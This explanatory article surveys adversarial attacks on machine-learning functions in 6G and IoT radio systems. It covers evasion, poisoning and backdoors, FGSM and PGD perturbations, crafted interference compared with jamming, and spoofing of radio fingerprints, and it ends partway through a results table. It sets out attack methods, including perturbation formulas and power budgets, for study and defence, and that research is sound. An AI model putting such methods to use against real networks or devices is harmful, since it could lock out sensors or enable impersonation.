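# Adversarial attacks and defences in 6G-connected Internet of Things systems

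## Learned functions in 6G and IoT systems, and the kinds of attack on them

Sixth-generation (6G) mobile networks are the planned successors to 5G, and the industry expects to launch them around 2030. Their designers want machine learning to replace hand-written algorithms in tasks such as measuring the radio path, aiming antennas and sharing out transmit power. Many of the devices on these networks will belong to the Internet of Things (IoT), which includes sensors, meters, cameras and machines that exchange data without a person operating them.

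An *adversarial attack* is a deliberate manipulation of a machine learning model's inputs or training data to make it err. An attacker who controls part of either can often find a small change that works. Much of the early research concerned images, and experiments on radio signals followed from about 2018. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in 6G Network-Assisted IoT Systems* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) brought the scattered wireless work together in one survey.

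### Where 6G stands in late 2026

Two organisations define 6G. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets the requirements a radio system must meet to be officially called IMT-2030. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), in which companies decide by consensus, writes the specifications that manufacturers build to.

An ITU working party agreed 20 draft performance requirements in February 2026, seven of them new with 6G, according to ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026). Its parent study group was scheduled to consider them for formal approval on 1 December. Under the timetable in ITU's *Submission, evaluation process and consensus building for IMT-2030* (2024), companies and standards bodies can propose candidate technologies from February 2027 to February 2029, independent groups deliver their evaluations by October 2029, and ITU completes the radio specifications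 in June 2030.

3GPP is still studying 6G in Release 20, and Release 21 will hold the first binding specifications, according to *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Release 21 will freeze its requirements in March 2027, architecture in June 2028, protocols in December 2028 and interface definitions in March 2029. As part of the current study, the radio group has agreed to support 5G's basic waveform (OFDM, which spreads a signal over many narrow frequencies) and its two families of error-correcting code, according to *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety* (Lipford, 2026). But there was still no binding 6G waveform or frame structure ahead of the plenary meeting that opens on 7 December 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting*. Hardware exists as prototypes,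 and China's second round of 6G trials had reached system testing by November, according to Global Times' *6G declaration in Shanghai calls for unified global standards* (2026).

The peak downlink rate that 3GPP approved for 6G in June 2026 is 36 gigabits per second, over 600 MHz of combined spectrum, which is far below earlier projections. Bui and colleagues wrote of an anticipated peak of 1 terabit per second, and Help Net Security's *6G network design puts AI at the center* gives a projection above 10 terabits per second. This gap matters when reading attack studies with "6G" in their titles, because their simulated networks are based on the researchers' guesses about 6G, not on a specification.

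### From a sensor to an AI service

A vibration sensor on a factory pump has to be cheap, because the factory needs hundreds, and has to run for years on one battery. So its maker gives it a small microcontroller, little memory and a radio that sleeps most of the time. Lipford describes Ambient IoT, an extreme case that 3GPP is now working on, in which low-power sensors harvest energy from sources such as sunlight or wind. Such a device cannot run a large neural network, or a computationally heavy defence for a small one.

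After the sensor takes a reading, the first learned model may be a small one on the device that decides whether the reading is unusual enough to send. A learned model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Training adjusts them over many examples to lower the *loss*, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. The parameters usually stay fixed after training, and the model computes an output for each new input. A neural network is a learned model with many simple layers and often millions of parameters.

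To send the reading, the device turns it into bits, adds redundant bits so that the receiver can repair errors, and maps groups of bits to *symbols*. A symbol is a complex number that sets the strength and phase of the radio wave for a moment. At the other end the base station measures the incoming wave at regular instants and gets a stream of complex numbers, the *radio samples*. These are what most learned radio functions take as input. For a single symbol $x$ the standard simplified picture is

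$$y = hx + n.$$

Here $y$ is the received sample and $h$ is the *channel*, a factor that describes how the path, including its reflections, weakens the wave and shifts its phase. The *noise* $n$ is random disturbance, much of it from the receiver's electronics. The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) is the ratio of signal power to noise power, expressed in decibels. At 20 dB the signal has a hundred times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB their powers are equal.

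The base station cannot recover $x$ without knowing $h$, so the device also sends a *pilot*, a symbol $p$ that both sides know in advance. Dividing the received pilot by $p$ gives an estimate of the channel, $\hat h = h + n/p$, and dividing the data samples by $\hat h$ approximately recovers the symbols. An error in $\hat h$ distorts every symbol that the receiver decodes with it. Conventional receivers smooth these estimates with statistical formulas, but a neural network can smooth them instead, and another can decode the symbols. Researchers have also used an *autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks trained together, one to transmit and one to receive, in place of the coder, the symbol mapper and the receiver. In semantic communication, the networks send only what the receiving task needs, such as the number on a licence plate instead of the whole photograph.

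Channel estimates across all antennas and frequencies make up the *channel state information* (CSI). A base station with many antennas needs it to aim a beam back at the sensor. If the uplink and downlink use different frequencies, the base station cannot measure the downlink, so the sensor measures it and reports back, which uses airtime and energy. A learned model can compress that report. Another can predict how the channel will have changed by the time the base station uses the report. Others estimate the best beam from measurements of only a few, locate the sensor, or divide the available power among users.

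In an Open RAN, a mobile radio network built from interoperable parts, the controllers behind the antennas run third-party applications (xApps and rApps) that may use learned models to divide capacity between services. Deeper in the network, analytics functions forecast load and intrusion detectors examine traffic. The reading then reaches a server, where an AI service assesses whether the pump's bearing is failing. The service's model may come from federated learning, in which devices at many factories compute updates to a shared model without sharing their raw data. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) separates "AI for network", which covers learned functions that run the network, from "network for AI", which covers the network's support for applications such as image recognition, and the pump's reading depends on both.

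How much of this exists outside laboratories varies a good deal:

| Learned function | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Malware detection, cloud classification | On sale for years |
| Network data analytics | In 3GPP's work since Release 15 (5G) |
| CSI prediction, beam prediction, positioning | In the Release 19 specifications (5G-Advanced) |
| CSI compression with one model on the device and its partner in the network | Under further study |
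| Channel estimation inside one receiver | A vendor's private choice; the standard need not mention it |
| Autoencoder links, semantic communication | Research |

The radio entries for Release 19 and CSI compression follow Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*. Operators may not have switched on every function that appears in a specification, and networks may also use AI that no specification mentions. According to *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* (2026), AI that works purely as an implementation technique leaves the signals on the air unchanged. A vendor could therefore put a neural network into its receiver without other companies having to change their equipment.

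3GPP does not standardise the models themselves, but Ngo and colleagues report that it does cover data collection, model delivery, performance monitoring and control by the operator. Proprietary models are harder to attack because they differ between vendors and their internals are private, but a two-sided function such as CSI compression forces companies to coordinate, which gives attackers an opening. In one training arrangement that Gao and colleagues describe, each side trains separately on shared datasets, so corrupted data would pass from one company to the other.

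### Kinds of adversarial attack

The most useful way to sort attacks is by when they happen. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model in use, without changing the model itself. The alteration is called the *perturbation*, and a budget limits its size. For attacks over the air, that budget is usually transmit power. In a well-documented case from 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight found that the commercial AI-based antivirus product Cylance favoured a particular pattern so strongly that they could hide malware from it by adding a list of selected strings. The method worked on all of the top ten malware programs they tried and on nearly 90% of a sample of more than 380 (Ferrag, Friha and colleagues, 2023, *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things*).

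A *poisoning attack* comes earlier and corrupts the data or updates from which a model learns. IoT systems are vulnerable to it because thousands of unattended devices may supply the training data. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that the attacker plants during training and that appears only when an input carries a chosen trigger. The model works normally without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test will not find the backdoor. Bui and colleagues call poisoning "causative" and backdoors "trojan" attacks, while Ferrag and colleagues count eight categories of attack. Two of these, Sybil and Byzantine attacks, matter mainly for federated learning. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many devices, and in a Byzantine attack, participants send arbitrary updates. Both are forms of poisoning when the aim is to corrupt the shared model.

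Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, such as the base station picking any beam that misses the sensor. A targeted attack must cause a particular error, such as the AI service classifying a failing pump as healthy, and is generally harder. Some attackers only gather information about how a model responds to given inputs or whose data it was trained on. This probing does not cause errors by itself, but it belongs with adversarial attacks because attackers often use it to prepare one. It gives them examples for training a *surrogate model*, a copy that imitates the target.

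Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A *white-box* attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute directly which change to the input raises the loss fastest. A *grey-box* attacker has some of this information. A *black-box* attacker has no access to the internals and can at most observe inputs and outputs. This attacker can build a surrogate model, attack that, and count on the perturbation to transfer to the target. If the target returns scores, the attacker can instead try many inputs and use the scores to guide the search. If it returns only a final decision, the search takes longer but still works. Bui and colleagues cite an experiment by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, in which 800 queries were enough to reach misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

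Those services answered every query, but a base station does not transmit its channel estimator's output, so an outsider has to infer it from side effects such as retransmissions. An attacker may also know every parameter of the model but not the channel from the attacking antenna to the receiver, in which case the perturbation arrives weakened and with the wrong phase. The attacker usually cannot see the legitimate signal before it arrives either, which explains the interest in *universal perturbations*, computed in advance to cause errors on many different inputs. Describing a wireless experiment as "white-box" therefore does not specify what the attacker knows about the channel or the legitimate signal.

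The experiments reviewed by Bui and colleagues support a modest but worrying conclusion, that secrecy about a model's internals is weak protection. The review goes further and concludes that black-box attacks challenge the belief that white-box attacks are superior, but its evidence for this is thin. One work it describes as a black-box attack appears in its bibliography as a comparison of reinforcement learning and evolution strategies, two families of learning methods. It also lists a single paper on radio signal classification twice and presents it as two findings. The claim cannot be right as it stands, because an attacker with full knowledge of a model can always run the black-box attack as well.

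### What does not count as an adversarial attack

*Jamming* overpowers a signal and is not designed against a particular model. However, a jammer can use ordinary noise to poison a model by timing it to affect what the model learns. For example, if a controller learns by trial and error which frequencies serve a factory best, an attacker can jam exactly those trials that would have taught it the right answer.

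*Spoofing* is pretending to be someone else. Replaying a recording of the pump sensor's own message is only spoofing, and a system with no learned part may accept it. Some networks would use a neural network to recognise devices by tiny quirks in their transmitters. An attacker who shapes a signal until that neural network classifies it as the pump sensor's has used an evasion attack to spoof the sensor's identity.

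A *protocol exploit* uses a flaw in the rules or the software rather than in a learned model. Attacks on pilots are harder to classify. Pilots are known signals, so an attacker can send the same pilot at the same time as the sensor, and the base station then measures a mixture of two channels. This is a protocol weakness because a conventional estimator fails just as a neural one does. If the attacker also reshapes the false pilot to exploit errors peculiar to the neural estimator, the exploit is an adversarial attack as well.

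Models can also fail without an attacker. In *accidental distribution shift*, the inputs in use differ from those in training. Gao and colleagues trained CSI-feedback models on channels from one simulator and tested them on channels from another, which uses a different generation method. Performance collapsed, but brief further training on the new channels recovered most of the loss. Someone could also cause a shift deliberately, for example by parking a metal-sided lorry beside the factory to produce channels unlike those in the training data. The base station might receive identical samples if the lorry were there for a delivery, so only the intention makes it an attack. The operator's remedy may be the same in both cases. The 3GPP framework that Gao and colleagues describe includes performance monitoring and a rapid fallback to the conventional algorithm.

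### What the 2024 survey covers

Bui and colleagues compared their survey with ten earlier ones and found none that covered all their topics, which range from data transmission and resource allocation to satellites and semantic communication. They also noted how little research existed on 6G and the IoT in particular. A drawback of the survey's breadth is that it describes tested and imagined attacks together, in similar language.

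Their general review of black-box attacks and their review of 6G-related IoT work both report experiments. In one, adding incremental learning raised the success rate of an attack on models for unmanned vehicles by 8.43%. In another, a malware detector for industrial devices reached 91% accuracy with a defence against evasion. The reviewers ran one simulation themselves, which compares crafted interference with jamming on an autoencoder link.

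In the chapter on open issues, the attacks on channel estimation and power allocation come from published experiments, but Bui and colleagues infer the danger to underwater acoustic receivers. The researchers they cite built such receivers and never attacked them. Bui and colleagues also infer the danger to models that identify a transmission's error-correcting code, and most of what they write about central servers and edge processors is inference too.

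They offer only suggestions about the newest technologies. These cover reconfigurable intelligent surfaces (panels that steer radio reflections), satellite links, the metaverse, semantic communication and new attacks on very large antenna arrays. Some of the suggestions are plausible, but the satellite argument is weak. They cite the finding that jamming can disrupt multi-beam satellites, and conclude that adversarial attacks can damage those that use deep learning. Jamming works by overwhelming a receiver with power, and they cite no experiment on whether a small, well-designed perturbation would mislead a satellite's neural network.

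## Crafted interference compared with ordinary jamming

Anyone with a transmitter can jam a sensor's signal with noise. Designing a perturbation against the receiver's neural network takes far more work, so it is only worthwhile if, at the same power, it does more damage or a different kind of damage.

### The received signal and the power budget

With an attacker present, the simplified picture of a radio link gains one term:

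$$y = hx + gd + n$$

As before, $x$ is the legitimate signal, $h$ its channel and $n$ the noise. The attacker transmits the perturbation $d$, which reaches the receiver through its own channel, $g$. Learned receivers usually process a block of $N$ samples, so each quantity becomes a list of $N$ complex numbers, or equivalently $2N$ real ones. A budget $P$ limits the total energy of the perturbation over the block, $\|d\|^2 \le P$. Jamming fits the same equation and budget, except that $d$ is random noise.

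The *perturbation-to-signal ratio* (PSR) compares the power of the two transmissions. At the receiver it is

$$\mathrm{PSR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\|gd\|^2}{\|hx\|^2}\ \text{dB},$$

and at the transmitters it is the same ratio without $g$ and $h$. These can differ enormously. Suppose the attacker is ten times as far from the base station as the sensor, in surroundings where power falls with the cube of distance. The perturbation then loses 30 dB more than the signal on the way. To reach a PSR of −6 dB at the receiver, the attacker has to transmit at 24 dB above the sensor, or about 250 times its power. Against a sensor that transmits at 10 milliwatts, that means 2.5 watts.

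*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) introduced the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) and the perturbation-to-noise ratio. In decibels, the perturbation-to-noise ratio is the PSR plus the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The paper calls a perturbation practically imperceptible to the receiver if it is no stronger than the noise. At an SNR of 10 dB, that allows a PSR of up to −10 dB.

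### Computing a perturbation

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let $L(y)$ be the model's loss on the received samples $y$, given the right answer. For a small change $\delta$ to the samples,

$$L(y+\delta) \approx L(y) + \delta^{\top}\nabla L(y).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(y)$ lists how fast the loss rises as each input number increases. The attacker cannot affect $L(y)$, so the task is to make $\delta^{\top}\nabla L(y)$ as large as possible. If no input number may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move every one of them by exactly $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

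$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(y)).$$

This limit suits images because it keeps any one pixel from changing visibly. A radio attacker has limited energy instead, so the best $\delta$ points along the gradient itself. (With the same energy, the sign version is about 2 dB less effective if the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian.) The attacker chooses $d$ but the receiver gets $gd$, so the best $d$ is proportional to $g^{*}\nabla L(y)$, where $g^{*}$ is the complex conjugate of $g$. Multiplying by $g^{*}$ cancels in advance the phase shift that the path will add.

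FGSM takes a single step and relies on the straight-line approximation all the way. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that its inventors designed it for speed and not to find the smallest perturbation that works. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give,

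$$y^{t+1} = \Pi\left(y^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(y^{t}))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under an energy budget, projecting just means scaling the perturbation down until it fits. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the region and add no randomness after that. The version of PGD printed by Bui and colleagues adds random noise at every step, which is not part of the original method.

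When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. One of their image classifiers, trained to resist attack, kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, which takes a single step, but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

Both methods need the input in advance, so an attacker who lacks it needs a universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions for such a perturbation $v$. With $f(y)$ as the model's decision, they are

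$$\|v\| \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\left[f(y+v) \ne f(y)\right] \ge \rho,$$

where $\xi$ limits the size and $\rho$ is the desired success rate. Their algorithm works through a set of examples. Whenever $v$ fails on one, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would alter the decision, adds it to $v$, and projects the sum back to the size limit. On images that played no part in the calculation, such perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of decisions, depending on the network. A perturbation computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half the decisions of each of the five others they tried.

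Sadeghi and Larsson found a shortcut for radio signals. They computed the gradient directions for a sample of 50 signals and took the first principal component, the single direction that aligns best with all of them. This took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the original algorithm, and caused more errors on their data.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier takes 128 complex samples as a vector $y$ of 256 real numbers and computes a score $w^{\top}y$ with fixed weights $w$. It chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if negative. A perturbation of energy $E$ that points along $w$ shifts the score by $\|w\|\sqrt{E}$.

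White noise of the same total energy spreads evenly over the 256 numbers, so each receives a random amount with variance $E/256$. Most of these contributions cancel out in the score, which changes by an average of zero with a standard deviation of

$$\|w\|\sqrt{E/256} = \tfrac{1}{16}\|w\|\sqrt{E}.$$

The aligned perturbation therefore moves the score 16 times as far, an advantage of 24 dB. A jammer would need 256 times the energy to make the standard deviation of the score equal the attacker's shift. Even then, the noise would push the score that far in the harmful direction only about 16% of the time.

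If the whole perturbation arrives with a phase error $\varphi$, its effect shrinks by the factor $\cos\varphi$. An error of 60 degrees halves the effect, which brings the advantage down to 18 dB. At 90 degrees the perturbation has no effect, and beyond that it pushes the score towards the right answer. The wavelength at 3.5 GHz, a common 5G frequency, is 8.6 centimetres, so a 60-degree error corresponds to a path-length change of only 1.4 centimetres.

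The advantage also depends on the number of inputs. It is $\sqrt{2N}$ for $N$ complex samples, so with 7 samples it falls to a factor of 3.7, or 11.5 dB. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples in general the same way: many tiny changes add up when they all push the model's output in the same direction. They showed this on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, where FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, however, the gradient differs from one input to the next, so a universal perturbation can only partly align with each one. The 24 dB figure therefore illustrates the effect but does not predict the advantage against a real receiver.

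### Copying the model

Anyone who considers crafted interference a worse threat than jamming has to assume that the attacker knows the model or can copy it, knows the channel to the receiver, can align the perturbation with the signal, and gains enough over a simple jammer to justify the effort.

In their first experiment, Sadeghi and Larsson gave the attacker full knowledge of the target neural network and of each incoming signal. The network identifies a signal's modulation (the scheme by which it encodes bits) from 128 complex samples, choosing among 11 types. The signals came from a public simulated dataset. A perturbation no stronger than the noise made the network misclassify every signal at all three SNR levels tested.

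Because equipment makers keep their models private, an attacker may have to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model. Sadeghi and Larsson built a surrogate with a quite different architecture from the target's and computed a universal perturbation for it. This harmed the original network almost as much as a perturbation computed from the network's own parameters. However, the attacker's task was easier because a public dataset described exactly the task that the target performed.

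Copying a perturbation can also work on an autoencoder link, though this is less obvious because the link's two networks invent their own signals during training and another pair might settle on different ones. In *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026) designed a perturbation against one simulated autoencoder and applied it unchanged to four others at a PSR of −6 dB. The block error rate, the share of messages decoded wrongly, rose from about 0.025 to between 0.074 and 0.080 for three related designs, and from 0.024 to 0.087 for a convolutional network, the least similar of the four.

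Ho and colleagues conclude that the perturbation exploits features that different receivers share. But they compare it with an undisturbed link, and noise of the same power would also have raised the error rate. By a rough calculation, Gaussian noise at that PSR would raise the error rate of a conventional code that sends 4 bits in 7 samples from 0.025 to between 0.07 and 0.08. So the added power alone might explain most of the damage.

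Another of their experiments is better evidence that a copied design matters. They trained several surrogates, computed a perturbation for each while letting the searches share candidates, and combined the results into one direction. On a low-noise link, using 10 surrogates instead of 4 raised the target's error rate from 0.0005 to 0.014, and using 14 raised it no further. The attacker in these tests knew how many bits and samples made up each message and which channel model the target had trained on, but could not query the target.

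### Arriving in phase and on time

Sadeghi and Larsson added their perturbations directly to the receiver's input, as if $g$ were 1. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) repeated the attack on the same modulation classifier with a simulated path from the attacker, including distance, obstacles and random fading. Perturbations designed without accounting for that path failed to fool the classifier within a limited power budget. Perturbations designed for the channel to one receiver considerably reduced accuracy there, but hardly affected a second receiver elsewhere.

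The linear example helps explain the failure. If all 128 samples arrive with the same unknown phase error, the perturbation still pushes the score in the harmful direction half the time, and its typical push is still 11 times that of noise. But Kim and colleagues gave each sample its own random channel coefficient. When each sample's phase shifts independently, the samples no longer push the score in the same direction, and the perturbation does about as much harm as noise of equal energy.

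In a network that uses the same frequency in both directions, an attacker can infer much of $g$, the reverse path, by measuring the base station's pilots. A moving attacker has to keep measuring, and a sensor that seldom transmits gives an attacker little to measure. Kim and colleagues also designed attacks for attackers who know less. One uses only the statistics of the channel and looks for a perturbation that suits many likely channels. Another is universal and relies on a surrogate model. They also computed a single broadcast perturbation to fool several receivers at once by considering all their channels together.

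Timing is easier for the attacker to handle. Sadeghi and Larsson found that their universal perturbations stayed nearly as harmful after any circular shift, in which the samples pushed off one end re-enter at the other. An attacker who repeatedly transmits the same 128 samples produces such a shift wherever the receiver's block begins. Repetition does not correct frequency errors, however. If the attacker's oscillator is off by one part in a million at 3.5 GHz, the perturbation's phase drifts by 60 degrees in about 48 microseconds.

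Ho and colleagues simulated many of these difficulties on autoencoder links, including fading, channel estimation errors, timing and frequency offsets, and extra path loss. They set the PSR at −6 dB at the transmitter and subtracted the errors that each channel caused alone. The attack still added errors under every condition, but far fewer when path loss was heavy. They retrained the autoencoder for each type of fading, which makes the test fairer than using a network on a channel it was not trained on.

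### The gain over a jammer

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2019) made the first direct comparison of crafted interference and ordinary jamming on an autoencoder link. The link sent 4 bits in 7 complex samples over a simulated channel with noise but no fading. Their universal perturbation raised the block error rate by orders of magnitude and did more harm than Gaussian noise at the same perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), measured at the receiver. An attack designed on a surrogate model and shifted randomly in time also did more harm than the noise. They saw the same pattern in ten other autoencoders with different parameters.

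Bui and colleagues ran a similar simulation for their 2024 survey. Their attacker knew the receiver's parameters and used FGSM, and the jammer sent Gaussian noise of similar received power. FGSM caused the higher block error rate as they increased the noise and interference. The result agrees with Sadeghi and Larsson's but adds little to it, since they built on the same attack design and gave the attacker full knowledge. The signal power they state, 50 dBm, is 100 watts, which no battery-powered sensor transmits. (Only the ratios between the powers affect a simulation like this.)

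Ho and colleagues give the most recent figures. They search for perturbations with a genetic algorithm rather than by following gradients, though a gradient method supplies some of the first candidates to give the search a good start. The algorithm keeps 100 candidates, recombines and randomly alters the best ones, and repeats this for 250 generations. On the link with 4 bits in 7 samples and a PSR of −2 dB, their white-box attack reached a block error rate of about 0.2, against 0.009 for jamming. With 3 bits in 5 samples and a PSR of −6 dB, the rates were about 0.001 for the attack and about 0.00001 for jamming.

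These ratios overstate the attack's advantage, because the error rate of a good code climbs steeply as noise increases. For a conventional code of the same length, raising the block error rate from 0.009 to 0.2 takes roughly three times as much noise power, or about 5 dB. A jammer could therefore match the crafted attack by roughly tripling its power. The attacker's advantage is real but modest, and well below the 11.5 dB of the linear example. A PSR of −2 dB is also not subtle, as the perturbation has 63% of the signal's power.

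Scores from the search can also overstate an attack's strength. To save time, Ho and colleagues judged each candidate on a single noisy transmission of every message, which favours candidates that happened to be lucky. In one setting, the winning perturbations had an average error rate of 0.68 during the search but only 0.24 on fresh noise, and the lower figure reflects the attack's actual effect. Averaging over ten noise samples made the search's estimate more accurate but did not produce a better attack.

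All of these studies use Gaussian noise as the jammer. Sadeghi and Larsson justify this choice by noting that it is the most harmful noise against an ideal code with Gaussian signals. A link with only 16 possible messages is far from that ideal, and they call for comparisons with more advanced jammers. A jammer that concentrated its power on the most vulnerable moments, without knowing anything about the neural network, might narrow the gap between ordinary jamming and crafted interference.

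Sadeghi and Larsson also compared the autoencoder with a conventional link that uses a Hamming code, a standard error-correcting code. The two links perform about equally well without interference. At a PSR of −6 dB, the conventional link made about as many errors under their crafted perturbation as under jamming, and it made fewer errors than the autoencoder in both cases. Dong, Wang and Yao (2021) also report in *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* that attacks degrade autoencoder links more than conventional ones.

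Conventional links are also vulnerable to crafted interference. Sadeghi and Larsson designed their perturbation for an autoencoder and then tried it on a Hamming code. An attacker who targeted the code itself would push the signal towards a neighbouring codeword, which differs in as few as 3 of the 7 positions. If the attacker knew the transmitted message, a PSR of about −3.7 dB would bring a noiseless signal to the decoder's decision boundary. Crafted interference is therefore effective partly because the attacker knows the receiver, whether or not that receiver is a neural network. The Hamming code's better result under plain jamming is firmer evidence in its favour, because noise is not designed against either link.

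The two attacks may also have much the same consequences for the pump sensor's operator. Data links normally add a checksum to each packet, so a wrongly decoded block usually leads to a retransmission rather than a false reading. Crafted interference and jamming would then both delay or block the data, and the attacker would choose between them mostly on the resources each requires and the risk of detection. A signal classifier has no such check on its output, and a crafted perturbation can make it produce one particular wrong answer, which noise cannot do reliably.

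The case for crafted interference over ordinary jamming is therefore stronger against classifiers than against autoencoder links. In Sadeghi and Larsson's 2018 experiment, a universal perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB cut the modulation classifier's accuracy by half and was far more effective than jamming of equal power. That classifier has 256 real-valued inputs, while the autoencoder has 14, and going by the linear example, the advantage over jamming should grow with the number of inputs. Researchers have also tested attacks on signal classifiers with real radios, whereas all the autoencoder results described here are simulated.

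### Several attackers at once

Most of this work assumes a single attacker. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates four attackers, each with 16 antennas and a maximum power of 10 milliwatts, against four receivers that decode the same transmission. Each attacker aims a beam at one receiver, but some of the beam's power leaks to the other three. Jiang and colleagues worry that the accumulated leakage could reveal the attack.

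The design has two parts. One neural network sets the four transmit powers from the receivers' positions, after training on 100,000 solutions from a conventional optimiser. A second network, the generator, produces the perturbation from random numbers and a description of the attacker's current channel and beam. It trains against a third network that learns to tell attacked signals from clean ones. Because the generator takes the channel as an input, it can adapt to a moving receiver without a new gradient search. In a timing comparison, generating perturbations took 0.57 seconds, while an iterative universal attack took almost an hour.

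Of the six attacks compared, this one had the highest success rate against each receiver, showed the least variation as channels changed, and left the received waveform closest to the clean one. Jiang and colleagues count a success whenever the decoder errs and the attacker has kept within the power limit, so their count includes errors that fading alone would have caused. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the errors of the undisturbed link. None of the other five attacks is ordinary jamming, so the experiment does not show how much the coordination gains over four noise transmitters.

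The evidence for "undetectable" in the paper's subtitle is also indirect. Jiang and colleagues measured the distance between the clean and attacked waveforms, but a receiver under attack has only the attacked one. They did not test whether a detector could recognise an attacked waveform on its own.

The study also assumes an "information-rich" adversary, to examine the worst case. All four attackers are synchronised with the transmitter and the receivers. During training, a central controller knows the receivers' positions, the estimated attack channels, the beams and the noise level. After training, the attackers still need up-to-date positions and channel estimates. Attackers who could track four receivers this closely would have solved most of the practical problems that make crafted interference difficult for a lone attacker.

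## Attacks on signal classification and device identification

Modulation classifiers have no checksum to catch their mistakes, and neither do models that identify which device sent a signal or detect people and objects from its reflections.

### Three tasks and what depends on them

The classifier that Sadeghi and Larsson attacked performs *modulation recognition*, which means it identifies how a signal encodes bits. The pump sensor's base station does not need this because the network assigns the modulation, but it is useful to receivers that have not agreed on a modulation with the transmitter. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists spectrum regulation, signals intelligence and electronic warfare among its uses. Monitoring stations can also use it to trace interference, for instance on the channels between aircraft and the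 ground. A wrong label can lead a regulator to pursue the wrong transmitter or miss an illegal one.

*Radio fingerprinting* identifies a transmitter by the imperfections of its hardware. Each oscillator runs at a slightly different frequency, and each amplifier distorts the signal slightly differently. These flaws are too small to disturb communication, but a classifier can learn them. The method appeals to IoT operators because it requires nothing from the device. Eavesdroppers can also use it to track a device that keeps changing its address. A classification error can lock out a genuine device, admit an intruder or make an eavesdropper lose track of its target.

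*Radio sensing* infers what is happening in a room or street from the way radio waves reflect. A person who moves changes the paths between a transmitter and a receiver, and therefore the channel state information (CSI), from which a model can recognise a gesture or a fall. Alarm companies and care homes are likely users, and Huang and colleagues expect combining sensing and communication to be an important research topic for 6G. If the model errs, a fall may go unnoticed. An attacker who only wants a false alarm doesn't need to perturb the signal, because walking past the antennas can trigger one. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks on Wi-Fi localisation and on the recognition of gestures and activities. A gesture spans many packets, so the attacker must keep the perturbation consistent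 across all of them.

### Wrong labels and stolen identities

Suppose the factory's network admits devices by their fingerprints alone. An attacker could perturb the pump sensor's signal until the classifier mislabels it. The network would then reject the readings or file them under another machine. This is an untargeted evasion attack, and its effect is similar to jamming. In *impersonation*, the attacker sends their own message and must make the classifier label it as coming from one chosen device. If the attack works, the network accepts a false report that the bearing is healthy.

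If every message must also carry a code computed with a secret key stored in the sensor, forging the fingerprint is not enough, because the attacker cannot compute the code for a false reading without the key. The fingerprint check therefore matters only if the attacker has obtained the key, because it is then the only remaining obstacle. Attackers can obtain keys from unattended devices, and *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025) names physical tampering as a weakness of key-based protection.

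The untargeted attack is still as effective, because a network that requires both checks rejects a genuine sensor that fails either one. Adding fingerprints to cryptography therefore gives some protection against stolen keys but creates a new way to lock devices out. An operator can reduce that risk by having a fingerprint mismatch raise an alarm instead of blocking the device.

### Perturbing the fingerprints of LoRa devices

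In their December 2025 study, Ma and colleagues recorded 20 transmitters in an office over five months. The transmitters use LoRa, a low-power, long-range radio standard for sensors. The receiver was a *software-defined radio*, which does most of its signal processing in software, placed two metres from the transmitter with nothing in between. They split the devices into two groups of ten and used 36,000 packets from each device in the first group to train a convolutional network and two types of recurrent network, LSTM and GRU, which process a signal step by step. Without an attack, all three classifiers identified more than 92% of packets correctly, even on later days.

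| What the attacker knew | Aim and method | PSR | Packets affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Any wrong label, FGSM | −54 dB | 87.2% (convolutional) |
| Everything | Any wrong label, PGD | −54 dB | 96.2% (convolutional) |
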